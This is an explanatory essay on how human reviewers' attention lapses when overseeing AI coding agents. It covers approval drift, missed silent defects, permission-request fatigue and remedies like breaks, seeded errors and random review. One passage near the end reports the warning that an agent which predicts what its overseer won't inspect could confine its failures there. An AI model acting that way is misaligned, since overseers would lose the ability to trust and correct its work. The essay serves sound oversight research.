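Code reviewers who stop reading closely might also write vaguer or more repetitive comments. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) looked for this pattern in 10,104 comments on code that AI agents had written. The people who wrote the comments had each reviewed at least ten code changes over about seven months. Their average approval rate rose from 30.5% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.6% in the later half, close to the rise in the similar study of 400 reviewers described at the start.

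The researchers measured how varied the comments' vocabulary was, how unpredictable their words were, how often they mentioned specific pieces of code, and how often they asked a question or proposed an action. None of these measures showed a clear trend. Most comments were short, with a median of 11 words, so there was little text in which a change could appear.

The researchers then trained a classifier to judge whether five consecutive comments came from the earlier or later half of a person's sequence. It used sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. They scored it with F1, which combines precision (the share of "late" judgments that are correct) and recall (the share of late comments that the classifier finds):

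F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Because 55% of the groups of comments were late, a program that always answers "late" has a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.71. The embedding classifier's F1 was barely better, at 0.74. But F1 favours a program that always answers "late", because it doesn't count correctly identified early groups. The classifier's accuracy was 66%, compared with 55% for always answering "late". It identified 88% of the late groups but only about 38% of the early ones.

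Even a much better classifier of this kind might not detect careless reviewing. "Late" means only that a comment came in the second half of a person's sequence, and a reviewer may have moved to another project by then. The researchers found that each person's early and late comments differed more than two random selections of the same person's comments would, but comments written close together often concern the same piece of work, so this difference could appear even if everyone stayed equally careful.

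Comments would also make a poor early warning, because approval rates tended to change before how specific the comments were, with little sign of the reverse. The records don't show whether the additional approvals were mistakes, since the agents' code may have improved over the seven months. Yu and his co-authors suggest that the clearest test would be to count defects found after approval, though this would miss any that remained undetected.

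## People overseeing AI coding agents

Reviewing an AI agent's code is a different task from watching Mackworth's clock, where anyone looking when the pointer skipped could see the skip. The programmer in the invented session could look directly at the faulty line in change thirty-four and miss the error unless she remembered the company's rounding rule and worked out what the line would do to an invoice. She also sets her own pace, so she can move on from a line before she understands it.

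The agent has usually also run some tests on its code. A test can reveal only the kind of mistake it was written to catch, but a list of passes looks like proof that the code is correct.

### How developers check an agent's work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Most of those interviewed rarely watched an agent work. They set limits and agreed a plan with it beforehand, then reviewed the finished result. The long, unbroken monitoring that produces the classic vigilance decrement may therefore be uncommon in this job. However, these developers mostly gave their agents small tasks, and people whose agents run for hours may work differently.

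The developers used shortcuts to get through the reviewing. They treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. They read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it, or skimmed the agent's summary of its changes. They also tended to trust the agent when the work was unfamiliar and they were least able to judge it. One developer had released a feature in Go, a language that was new to them a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," the developer said, but admitted to being no judge of Go.

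Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the amount of code agents produce, rather than laziness. Good tests save a lot of reading, but none of the shortcuts would likely have exposed the rounding mistake in the invented session, because no test covered it and each line looked reasonable on its own.

Estimates of how many people read an agent's code vary widely. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *MemoSync* that 10 of 12 developers rarely read it line by line and inspected it only when the results were wrong, so they would seldom find a silent defect. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), a study of creativity in programming, 11 of the 16 participants who had an AI write their code then examined it by hand. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 people who work with coding agents in *Let the Agent Do It?*, and 73.9% said they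 manually reviewed the agent's changes. Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the questions, since someone who glances through a list of edited lines can truthfully claim to have reviewed them without having read each one.

### An experiment with silent defects

After the interviews described at the start, Dissanayake and colleagues tested how well people check an agent's code. The 36 participants were aged 19 to 35, and most rated their Python skills as intermediate. Each used a coding agent to write six short functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, one of the agent's functions was correct, one had a silent defect, and one had an error that made the supplied checks fail. A comment with the failed checks pointed out that error.

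Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. Each function had to pass the supplied checks before they could submit it, but they were told in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality. After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had performed.

One task was to add up a member's approved, refunded and cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and the checks still passed. A participant could expose the defect by entering a charge and a refund of the same amount, because the balance should then be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal it.

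Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 for defects they fixed and 4.12 for defects they missed, so asking participants how sure they were would have told a manager very little about whether they had missed a defect.

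Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect, so the difference overstates the benefit of working slowly. Participants also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they caught the defect (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Neither eye movements nor smartwatch measurements reliably distinguished successes from misses.

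Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were a better indicator of whether they had caught a defect than their confidence was. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost one point more thorough on the task where they caught the defect. But they gave these ratings after finishing each task, so finding a defect may have made them feel more thorough.

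### Where the checking broke down

Few participants accepted the code after running only the required checks. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did something more. The table shows how many reached each later stage.

| | First round (36 defects) | Second round (35 defects) |
|---|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 15 | 20 |
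| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it after these steps | 9 | 17 |
| Fixed it by any route | 10 | 18 |

Of the 43 misses, 29 arose when participants had to decide what to check. In 23 of these they did only something general, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own work, and in the other six they relied on the required checks alone. In five more cases, participants tested a sensible risk that had nothing to do with the defect. In another five, they produced output that showed the defect but did not realise what it meant, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

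A log of how often people run code or question the agent would therefore make most of these participants look careful. One participant who ran tests noticed that the supplied example never checked whether the function ignored capital letters, tested that, and caught a defect. Another also ran tests, but when those and the required checks passed, assumed the solution was correct without asking what the tests left out.

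Participants missed 26 of 36 defects in the first round. Most of these misses can't be explained by a long session or a long record of good work by the agent, because participants had completed only two short practice problems, one of them without the agent, and at most two other tasks. Success depended heavily on the errors themselves, with participants resolving 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% of those in the hardest task. More skilled programmers also did better. Beginners fixed about 17% of their silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants with more experience of AI agents did no better than those with less.

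The effect of relying on the agent is harder to estimate because nobody reviewed the same code believing that a person had written it. Some participants may have trusted the agent too much from the beginning, while others might have missed the same defects even in a colleague's code.

Participants fixed 27.8% of silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, the opposite of a simple decline over time. They did extra checking about equally often in both rounds, but in the second they were better at recognising a defect when they had evidence of it. Smartwatch readings suggest that they also became physically calmer during the session, so signs of lower arousal did not coincide with worse checking.

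The feedback between rounds probably helped. One participant, who had expected to do well on all three tasks, learned that one solution was wrong and decided that there "might be a trap in the questions". Practice may also have helped. These gains could have hidden a vigilance decrement, but the experiment had no group that worked just as long without feedback, which would be needed to detect one. Participants' judgement of their own work improved little, as their average confidence on the silent-defect tasks only fell from 4.17 to 4.09.

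### The next task after a visible failure

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one task with correct code in between. This looks like evidence that a failure makes people check more carefully and that a single success is enough to make them relax again.

The second figure comes from only six people. Most of them contributed two results, so a few weak programmers could each have added two poor ones. The six also encountered the silent defect at the end of each round, because the order of conditions stayed the same for each participant. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, and their statistical test, which accounted for repeated results from the same person, only just reached significance (p = .046).

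The size of the difference is also odd. Participants fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in their round. If a visible failure sharpened their checking for a while and the effect then wore off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, but it fell to 9%. Most of the gap between the two groups therefore comes from the six people's very poor results, and little of it from a benefit in the other group.

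Another possibility is that the visible failure led participants to trust the supplied checks too much. The checks had caught that error, so a later pass may have seemed more convincing. The engineering students in Reichenbach and colleagues' study, who stayed more careful for two hours after an early failure, had no such checks and discovered the wrong diagnosis by looking at the readings themselves. Nobody has tested whether this explains the difference, but an experiment could vary whether people find the first error themselves or learn of it from a failed check.

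### Effort and fatigue

Checking an agent's work may be tiring even when the agent saves time overall. Fan, Liu, Pan and Zhang tested this with 60 people, who worked on three Python tasks without AI and with one AI model through three interfaces. *When Help Hurts*, CHI 2026 map's online review of their paper, reports that people with AI finished faster, made fewer mistakes and reported less workload. But stress and fatigue rose from task to task, and the researchers linked part of this rise to what they called verification load.

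Fan and colleagues calculated verification load from failed runs, the time before the code first compiled, repeated rewriting, pauses, and switches between activities. A high score could mean that someone was working hard to check the AI's code, or that the task was difficult, which would also cause stress. Pauses are especially hard to interpret because, in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people who caught a defect spent a larger share of the time without typing. Fan and colleagues' result makes verification fatigue plausible, but they studied it mostly within a single session, and a rise in fatigue doesn't show that people missed more errors.

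People may not notice the extra effort of working with an AI chatbot. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 20 students read six pieces of Java code, three of them with help from a chatbot. A small motor on each student's arm or shoulder vibrated every few seconds, and the student pressed a button in response. With the chatbot, students responded 11.2% more slowly, but they rated their workload about the same. They were still about 7% slower during the quizzes that followed, when they could no longer use the chatbot.

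White and colleagues conclude that using AI took hidden mental effort, but slower responses can have other causes. Researchers who study partially automated cars have used a similar measure and suggested that drivers respond more slowly because they have too little to do. Some of the students said they had skimmed the code or read the chatbot's explanation instead, which sounds more like disengagement than strain. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) also found that a brain signal which tends to rise with mental effort was lower when people programmed with AI. But writing a program and reading someone else's are different tasks, so AI could make one take less effort and the other more.

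For some developers, the extra work comes from feeling responsible for the result. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) quotes one who said AI had increased the workload because "I need to look through the result line by line". This developer was tired from checking carefully. A complacent developer avoids that fatigue by not checking, so a manager who measured only fatigue could easily mistake the complacent developer for the healthier worker.

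### Approving commands one at a time

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Answering these requests resembles a laboratory vigilance task much more than reviewing code does. The requests come quickly, nearly all are harmless, and most take only a second to approve. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Over time, people may stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

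Salerno and colleagues surveyed 107 people about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. However, 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, so a person who clicks through routine requests may still stop at one that looks dangerous.

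Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. The high approval rate isn't by itself evidence of carelessness, because a perfect supervisor would also approve 97% of requests if that many were safe. The rejection rate for plans suggests that users push back when they have something substantial to read. But people can also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, while a routine command gives them little to have an opinion about.

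Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the dangerous request came early, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more others.

This resembles Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment, in which each volunteer faced one failure either early or late, but it involved far more people. It is the most direct evidence that people overseeing a coding agent catch fewer errors as a session goes on. However, there are good reasons to be cautious in interpreting the fall from 17% to 5%.

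Each tester saw only one dangerous request, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when each tester saw the request. If it did not, the testers who got past fifty requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest, and they might have approved a dangerous command just as readily at the start. Even with random timing, people who had seen fifty harmless requests would have worked longer, had more reason to trust the agent, and had more time to learn that danger was rare. The experiment can't separate these causes. Anthropic also does not report how often the testers refused safe commands, so it is unclear whether they stopped reading the requests or became less willing to refuse them.

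The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a mistake could not damage their own projects, which may have made them less careful than usual. The company also had an interest in the outcome, since it published the figures when it announced that an automated check would replace most permission requests by default. Still, about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. If that is typical, the decline during the session adds fairly few misses to the many that would happen anyway.

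Many users have also stopped answering permission requests. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. The user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31 of the 105, including some of the 80, the request did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script can look routine even when the script is destructive, so a user could read the whole request and still approve it.

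These reports can't show how risky automatic approval is, because they leave out all the sessions in which it caused no trouble. They do show that a person can miss an agent's error without any lapse of attention. Someone who has turned off approval requests has none to check, and even a fully alert person can miss an error if the request is uninformative. The problem also affects non-programmers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that people without software backgrounds often explicitly approved actions that went beyond what they had asked an agent to do.

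### Approvals over seven months

The best evidence of how people's reviewing changes over months comes from Yu and colleagues, who analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people working on public software projects in 2025. Each reviewer had judged at least ten changes submitted by agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin. The researchers pooled the reviews, ordered them by how many agent changes the reviewer had already judged, and divided them into ten equal groups.

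Reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the first decile and 42.4% in the last. This rise is larger than the one between the two halves of people's records because it compares the extremes of the same trend. Requests for changes halved, from 11.2% of reviews to 5.6%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Overall, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest stayed the same.

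Reviewers took longer to respond as they gained experience. The median time between the submission of a change and its review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of their records to 13.5 hours in the later half. This includes the time a change waited for someone to open it, so the increase doesn't mean reviewers read more carefully.

To check whether reviewers were becoming more lenient in general, Yu and colleagues also collected 11,415 reviews of code that people had written for the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' changes and 37.8% of people's. By June, approval of people's changes had fallen to 29.1%, about ten percentage points below the rate for agents. Reviewers' greater willingness to approve agents' work evidently did not extend to people's work.

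This comparison has its own weakness, because the mix of work may have changed. If programmers increasingly gave routine changes to agents and kept the difficult ones for themselves, approval would rise for agents and fall for people even if reviewers judged both as strictly as before. The typical size of the agents' changes stayed about the same, which counts slightly against this explanation, but size doesn't reliably indicate difficulty. The researchers also compared monthly totals for the two kinds of code rather than tracking how each reviewer treated both.

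The agents themselves may have improved, since all the main ones received updates during the year. Yu and colleagues tried to rule this out by testing whether approval depended more on the date or on how many agent changes a person had already reviewed. The number of reviews predicted approval better. But each person's review count rose over time, and half the reviewers had done seventeen reviews or fewer, so the two effects are very hard to separate.

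Yu and colleagues think the fall in comments suggests habituation, in which people inspect less after repeated good experiences. They argue that reviewers who had good reason to trust the agents would approve more but inspect the code just as closely. But fewer comments are also what one would expect if the code had improved, because a reviewer who reads carefully and finds nothing wrong has little to write. And if the agents were making fewer errors, inspecting their work less would be reasonable, as the calculation of what a check is worth showed.

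A reviewer may approve more of an agent's changes over time because the changes have improved or because the reviewer has become careless. Suppose 28 of an agent's first hundred changes are good enough to approve, and 42 of its last hundred are. A reviewer who judges every change correctly approves 28 and then 42, and leaves fewer comments on the last hundred. If only 28 of the last hundred are good enough, a careless reviewer who also approves 14 faulty changes has the same approval record, and the comments may look similar too.

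Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measure of the code's quality, so the data cannot distinguish over-reliance from justified trust. The data do show long-run drift in how often people approve agents' work. Each record also includes the time of the review, so someone could look for a decline within a day by comparing the first and last reviews in a long sitting.

Usage data from Anthropic show a similar drift towards letting agents act freely. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the agent, according to Anthropic, which gives many of them time to develop such habits. The Decoder reported that new users let it run with fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the figure is over 40%, according to jc-aiwiki, an online summary of the same data. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, at a rate of about 9%,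 compared with 5% for people who have used it about ten times.

Experienced users may interrupt the agent more often because they have stopped approving every step and instead watch for signs of trouble. They may also be giving it more ambitious tasks, which go wrong more often. Either way, users have to notice a problem before they interrupt, so their higher interruption rate is weak evidence that they catch defects with no obvious signs.

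## What reduces late misses

Rest can make a tired operator more alert, but it gives her no reason to trust the agent less. A remedy that reduces late misses in a laboratory can therefore fail at work if the misses there have a different cause.

### Breaks and changes of task

Rest is the oldest remedy for the vigilance decrement. A half-hour break restored Mackworth's volunteers to full performance. But they worked without an automated agent, so their recovery doesn't show that rested operators check a reliable agent more closely. Frequent breaks may also not always be necessary. In Buser's field study of airport officers, detection fell during long sessions only when the officers worked fast, so a slower pace might help as much as breaks.

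A five-minute break after every half-hour of work takes up a seventh of the working day. Moving people to other work avoids that loss, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend both breaks and switching. They suggest switching people between tasks, or between doing a task with and without AI, and dividing long-running jobs among several overseers. But switching may restore less attention than resting. Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, interrupted a long watch with either a break or other tasks, and people recovered best after the break. A reviewer who takes over halfway through also has to learn what the earlier changes did, and may trust the agent as much as the previous reviewer did. The Royal Majesty's officers changed watch every four hours, and each new officer relied on the same faulty GPS.

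Mitchell and colleagues point out that scheduled breaks have a clear advantage because operators get them even when they haven't noticed their attention slipping.

### Giving the task back for ten minutes

An operator can also take over the agent's work for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996), using a flight simulation much like the one from 1993. Volunteers steered and managed fuel for three half-hour sessions while an automated routine watched the engine gauges. For the first 40 minutes, everyone caught few of the routine's failures. One group then watched the gauges by hand for ten minutes before the automation took over again. In another group, only people who had been monitoring badly switched to watching by hand for those ten minutes. The remaining volunteers kept the automation throughout.

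Both groups that spent ten minutes on manual control caught significantly more failures in the roughly 40 minutes that remained. It's less clear why this helped. The manual spell gave people practice at spotting malfunctions, but it also made malfunctions more common for a while, because the routine was no longer fixing most of them, and it interrupted a long stretch of dull monitoring. A group that spent the ten minutes resting would have helped separate these explanations.

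Assigning a period of manual work only to people who need it saves time, but requires identifying them first. The simulator's computer detected every missed failure, whereas an employer would have to plant errors deliberately to find out who misses them.

*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) pooled 35 studies of adaptive automation, in which people and machines exchange tasks as conditions change. Compared with fixed automation or manual work, adaptive automation improved how well people noticed and handled problems by about 0.30 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55). If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person with adaptive automation would do better than about 62% of people without it. But several of these studies gave people more automated help when they were busy, which is nearly the reverse of handing a task back, so the average is weak evidence about the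 ten-minute remedy.

Regular manual work might also slow the loss of skill over years. In a review of adaptive automation, the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes the reactor designer NuScale's plan for operators to occasionally do some automated tasks by hand. Johnson found no study that had measured whether this preserves skill in the long run.

The added time depends on how much longer it takes to do a task manually than to check the agent's work. The programmer needs 200 minutes to check forty changes properly at five minutes each. If writing one of them herself takes an hour, she adds 55 minutes to the session.

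### Failures during training

Trainers can show operators what a failure looks like before a real one happens. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tried this with 24 engineering students in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, using a version of the simulated spacecraft life-support system that Reichenbach and colleagues used later. Its automated aid raised alarms and suggested diagnoses, and the experimenters warned all the students that it could fail. For half the students, the aid also failed to report two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenters told those students how many faults they had caught.

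The students then worked for 100 minutes and faced fourteen more faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, did not report the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Met unreported faults in training | Had only the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute when there was no alarm | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Missed the first unreported fault | 18% | 80% |
| Missed the second unreported fault | 18% | 22% |
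| Relevant readings opened to check a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | about three-quarters | about three-quarters |

The groups differed greatly on the first unreported fault, even with only about ten people in each. By the second, the difference had almost gone, presumably because the students who had not met failures in training had now met a real one. That one live failure seems to have taught them about as much as two failures in training taught the others, but in training nobody gets hurt.

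The training did not reduce errors of commission. Students who had learned that the aid could miss a fault monitored the system more closely when the aid raised no alarm, but they did not check its diagnoses any more thoroughly. Bahner and colleagues also describe a companion experiment in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. Those students later checked diagnoses more carefully but did not look at the system more often when there was no alarm. People apparently learn to distrust only the function that failed them. A programmer who has practised only on changes that fail their tests may be no better prepared for a defect that the tests miss.

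*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias. That fits the wrong diagnoses in Bahner and colleagues' experiment, but it is too broad for the missed alarms. The students took the test on the same day as the training, so the results can't show whether the benefit lasts for weeks. Including failures in the training added little work, since operators need training anyway, but students who had experienced failures then opened about a third more readings per minute.

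### Accountability for accuracy

An operator may know that an agent can fail but still not think checking it is worth the effort. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, tried to change this by telling people they would have to answer for their work. People who expected to account for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias.

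This remedy takes little effort, but whether it works depends on what people are held accountable for. If a manager counts how many changes the programmer approves each day, the programmer has a reason to skim. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and keeping the reviewer's role separate from anyone who benefits when the work passes.

Accountability may work less well on experienced people, or on people who already feel responsible. In Mosier and colleagues' 1998 experiment, in which airline pilots responded to a false engine-fire warning, telling some pilots that they were accountable made no clear difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Reviewers who fear blame for missed errors can also protect themselves by rejecting good work,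 and an employer who counts only the misses may not notice this harm.

### Seeded errors with feedback

Seeded errors can reduce misses as well as measure them, because they make errors less rare. If an agent gets one change in fifty wrong and a colleague plants an error in another one in fifty, the reviewer encounters errors twice as often. Finding out that she missed a planted error also shows her that the agent may have made mistakes even when she noticed none.

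The evidence on what reduces late misses is mostly indirect. Periodic feedback reduced the loss of sensitivity in an eighteen-minute vigilance task, and Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed more silent defects after learning their results, although practice may also have helped. The airport studies show that projected threats can be used to measure an officer's performance, but the studies did not compare officers who saw them with officers who did not.

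Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed seeded error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. A single miss justifies some of these responses better than others. Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of seeded errors when she is alert and 60% when she has relaxed, and she is relaxed 30% of the time. After one miss, the chance that she has relaxed is

(0.30 × 0.60) ÷ [(0.30 × 0.60) + (0.70 × 0.20)] = 56%

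That is enough to suggest a coffee break, which does little harm if she was alert after all, but it is a poor reason to send her on a training course.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers in this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results for other purposes. Reviewers may also learn to score well without reviewing better, for instance by looking for the kinds of mistakes their colleagues like to plant.

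### Judging before seeing the answer

People tend to agree with a recommendation more readily if they see it before forming their own view. Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think when they make a decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, introduced it as a remedy for over-reliance on AI advice and tested three versions with 199 people. One asked people to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only on request.

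People relied on wrong suggestions less with these designs than when the AI gave its suggestion and an explanation straight away. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs also mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, so they may be least helpful to the people most inclined to skim.

In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional finding before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often when it was wrong, but also when it was right, which is a drawback of the method. They did not take longer, which answers a common objection to it.

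Disagreeing with an AI more often reduces total mistakes only if it prevents more errors than it adds. Suppose an AI makes 100 recommendations and five are wrong. A reviewer who accepts four of the wrong ones and rejects two of the right ones makes six mistakes. If judging each case before seeing the AI's recommendation leads her to accept only two of the wrong ones but reject six of the right ones, she makes eight. Dell'Acqua's recruiters already rejected many correct recommendations, so they had little need for encouragement to disagree more.

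Code is often easier to judge in advance than an X-ray, because a programmer can work out what a program should produce without writing it. Before opening change thirty-four, she could have worked out the total for an invoice with three lines of £2.336 each. Rounding only the total gives £7.01, but the agent's code would have given £7.02. The check would have taken a minute or two, but it would have exposed the mistake only if she remembered the company's rule to round only the total.

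### A trial of nudges for physicians

A nudge changes how people see a choice without restricting it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomly divided 72 physicians into two groups and gave everyone six written cases. For each case, the physicians could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

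One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the light's color depended on the average of confidence ratings from three language models. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

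Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The plan required everyone to have at least ten hours' training in using language models, so the nudge apparently raised scores beyond what training had achieved.

Physicians earned marks for listing possible diagnoses, weighing the evidence for and against them, reaching the right one and choosing sensible next steps, so a gain of 7.6 points doesn't mean that they caught 7.6% more of the errors. The comparison also doesn't show whether the general accuracy figure or the traffic light caused the gain.

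The traffic light probably helped in a different way from cognitive forcing. It showed physicians where to look, which is useful when attention is scarce, but it was also another automated aid. If all three models are confidently wrong about the same case, the light turns green and may make a physician less likely to notice the error. One of the three models was GPT-5.1, which was in effect rating its own kind of advice.

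The trial is good evidence that a cheap change to a screen can improve decisions in a session of about 75 minutes. It is weaker evidence about late misses, because half the recommendations were wrong and no physician had a long run of good advice that could lead to complacency. The physicians saw the cases in random order, so a larger trial of the same design could compare the nudge's effect on early and late cases.

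### Proposals for coding agents

Most proposals for coding agents would use the operator's attention more sparingly. Mitchell and colleagues propose specifying in advance what an agent may do without asking, so that it requests approval only when a decision needs human judgement. Anthropic's automated check on permission requests is based on similar reasoning.

Suppose ten of an agent's 10,000 requests are dangerous. A filter sends nine of the dangerous ones and 5% of the harmless ones to the operator, and lets the rest run. She sees about 509 requests, of which one in 57 is dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 without the filter. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused 13.6% of dangerous requests. To stop as many as she would at that rate without the filter, the operator has to refuse only 15.1% of the dangerous requests that reach her, which seems likely when she has so many fewer to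 read. But the tenth dangerous request runs without anyone seeing it, so this arrangement is safe only if the filter rarely misses the most damaging commands.

The earlier calculation of what a check is worth implies that review should concentrate on actions that could be damaging or irreversible. This requires someone to judge the possible damage correctly before the review begins, so it would not have helped with change thirty-four, which looked like a minor edit.

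Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, also propose adjusting alerts to the operator's workload. Their system is for submarine crews who monitor cybersecurity alerts alongside other duties. It would estimate the crew's workload from information the vessel already records, such as its depth and the number of nearby ships. It would delay minor alerts during torpedo evasion with no outside communications, and show the operator more alerts during quiet periods with communications open, when a cyberattack is more likely.

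Conklin and colleagues recognise that showing a crew few alerts could itself cause complacency, because the crew may come to assume that the system has dealt with the rest correctly. They would therefore log every alert the system handled alone and regularly make the operator review some of them. Their central claim, that a vessel's surroundings predict how well its crew reviews alerts, is still a hypothesis.

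Forced review works best if the agent cannot predict which items a person will read. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent able to predict what its overseer will not inspect could confine its failures to those items. Choosing items at random prevents that. It also keeps the operator from counting unread work as correct when estimating the error rate. Random review catches few errors directly, though. If the agent gets 2% of its changes wrong, and the programmer reads a random tenth of all changes and catches 80% of the errors she reads, she finds one error in every 625 changes, or about one every sixteen sessions.

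Mitchell and colleagues list possible measures but do not test them. For many of the measures, the closest evidence comes from other kinds of work.

| Proposal | What the operator does | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recording a view first | Writes down a judgement before seeing the agent's | Reduced over-reliance on AI advice, but also agreement with good advice |
| Regular work without AI | Does the task by hand at intervals | Ten minutes of manual monitoring helped in a flight simulation |
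| Enforced breaks | Stops at set times | Restored detection on Mackworth's clock |
| Reviewing in batches | Reads related changes together after a complete piece of work | No trial reported |
| Questions at risky moments | Says what assumption an approval rests on | No trial with agents reported |
| Review based on workload | Sees fewer minor alerts when busy | None yet; Conklin and colleagues propose testing it |

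Reviewing in batches might make some errors easier to notice, such as two changes that are harmless separately but conflict. It might also produce a list so long that the operator skims it. An experiment could test which effect is larger by showing operators the same seeded errors either one change at a time or in batches.

### The European oversight duty

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override or stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much.

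Under Article 26, organizations that use such systems must themselves assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, as *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) explains in its guidance for hospitals. In a study it cites, only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

Dennstädt and colleagues wrote that the high-risk rules would apply from August 2026, but the EU has since postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) lists the new dates as December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary coding agent working on a billing program would not normally count as high-risk, so the programmer's employer would have no such duty.

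Article 14's awareness requirement is modest. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, 80% of the students who had only a warning that the aid could fail missed its first silent failure. A company could satisfy a narrow reading of Article 14 with a notice on the screen, but the notice alone would probably prevent few late errors. The duty to provide training and support could achieve more if organizations let people practise on real failures and give them enough time to check.

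### Designing systems that need less vigilance

Some critics would say that all these remedies pursue the wrong goal, and that if people are bad at watching reliable machines for hours, engineers should build systems that stay safe when nobody is watching closely. Moray and Inagaki make a similar complaint, that researchers blame operators for poor design.

NuScale's designers gave reactor operators plenty to do, with checkpoints between the stages of an automated startup. They also placed the reactors in a pool that can cool them for more than 30 days after a loss of power, without electric pumps. This gives an operator who reacts slowly to a power failure far more time to recover than one whose reactor needs pumps within the hour.

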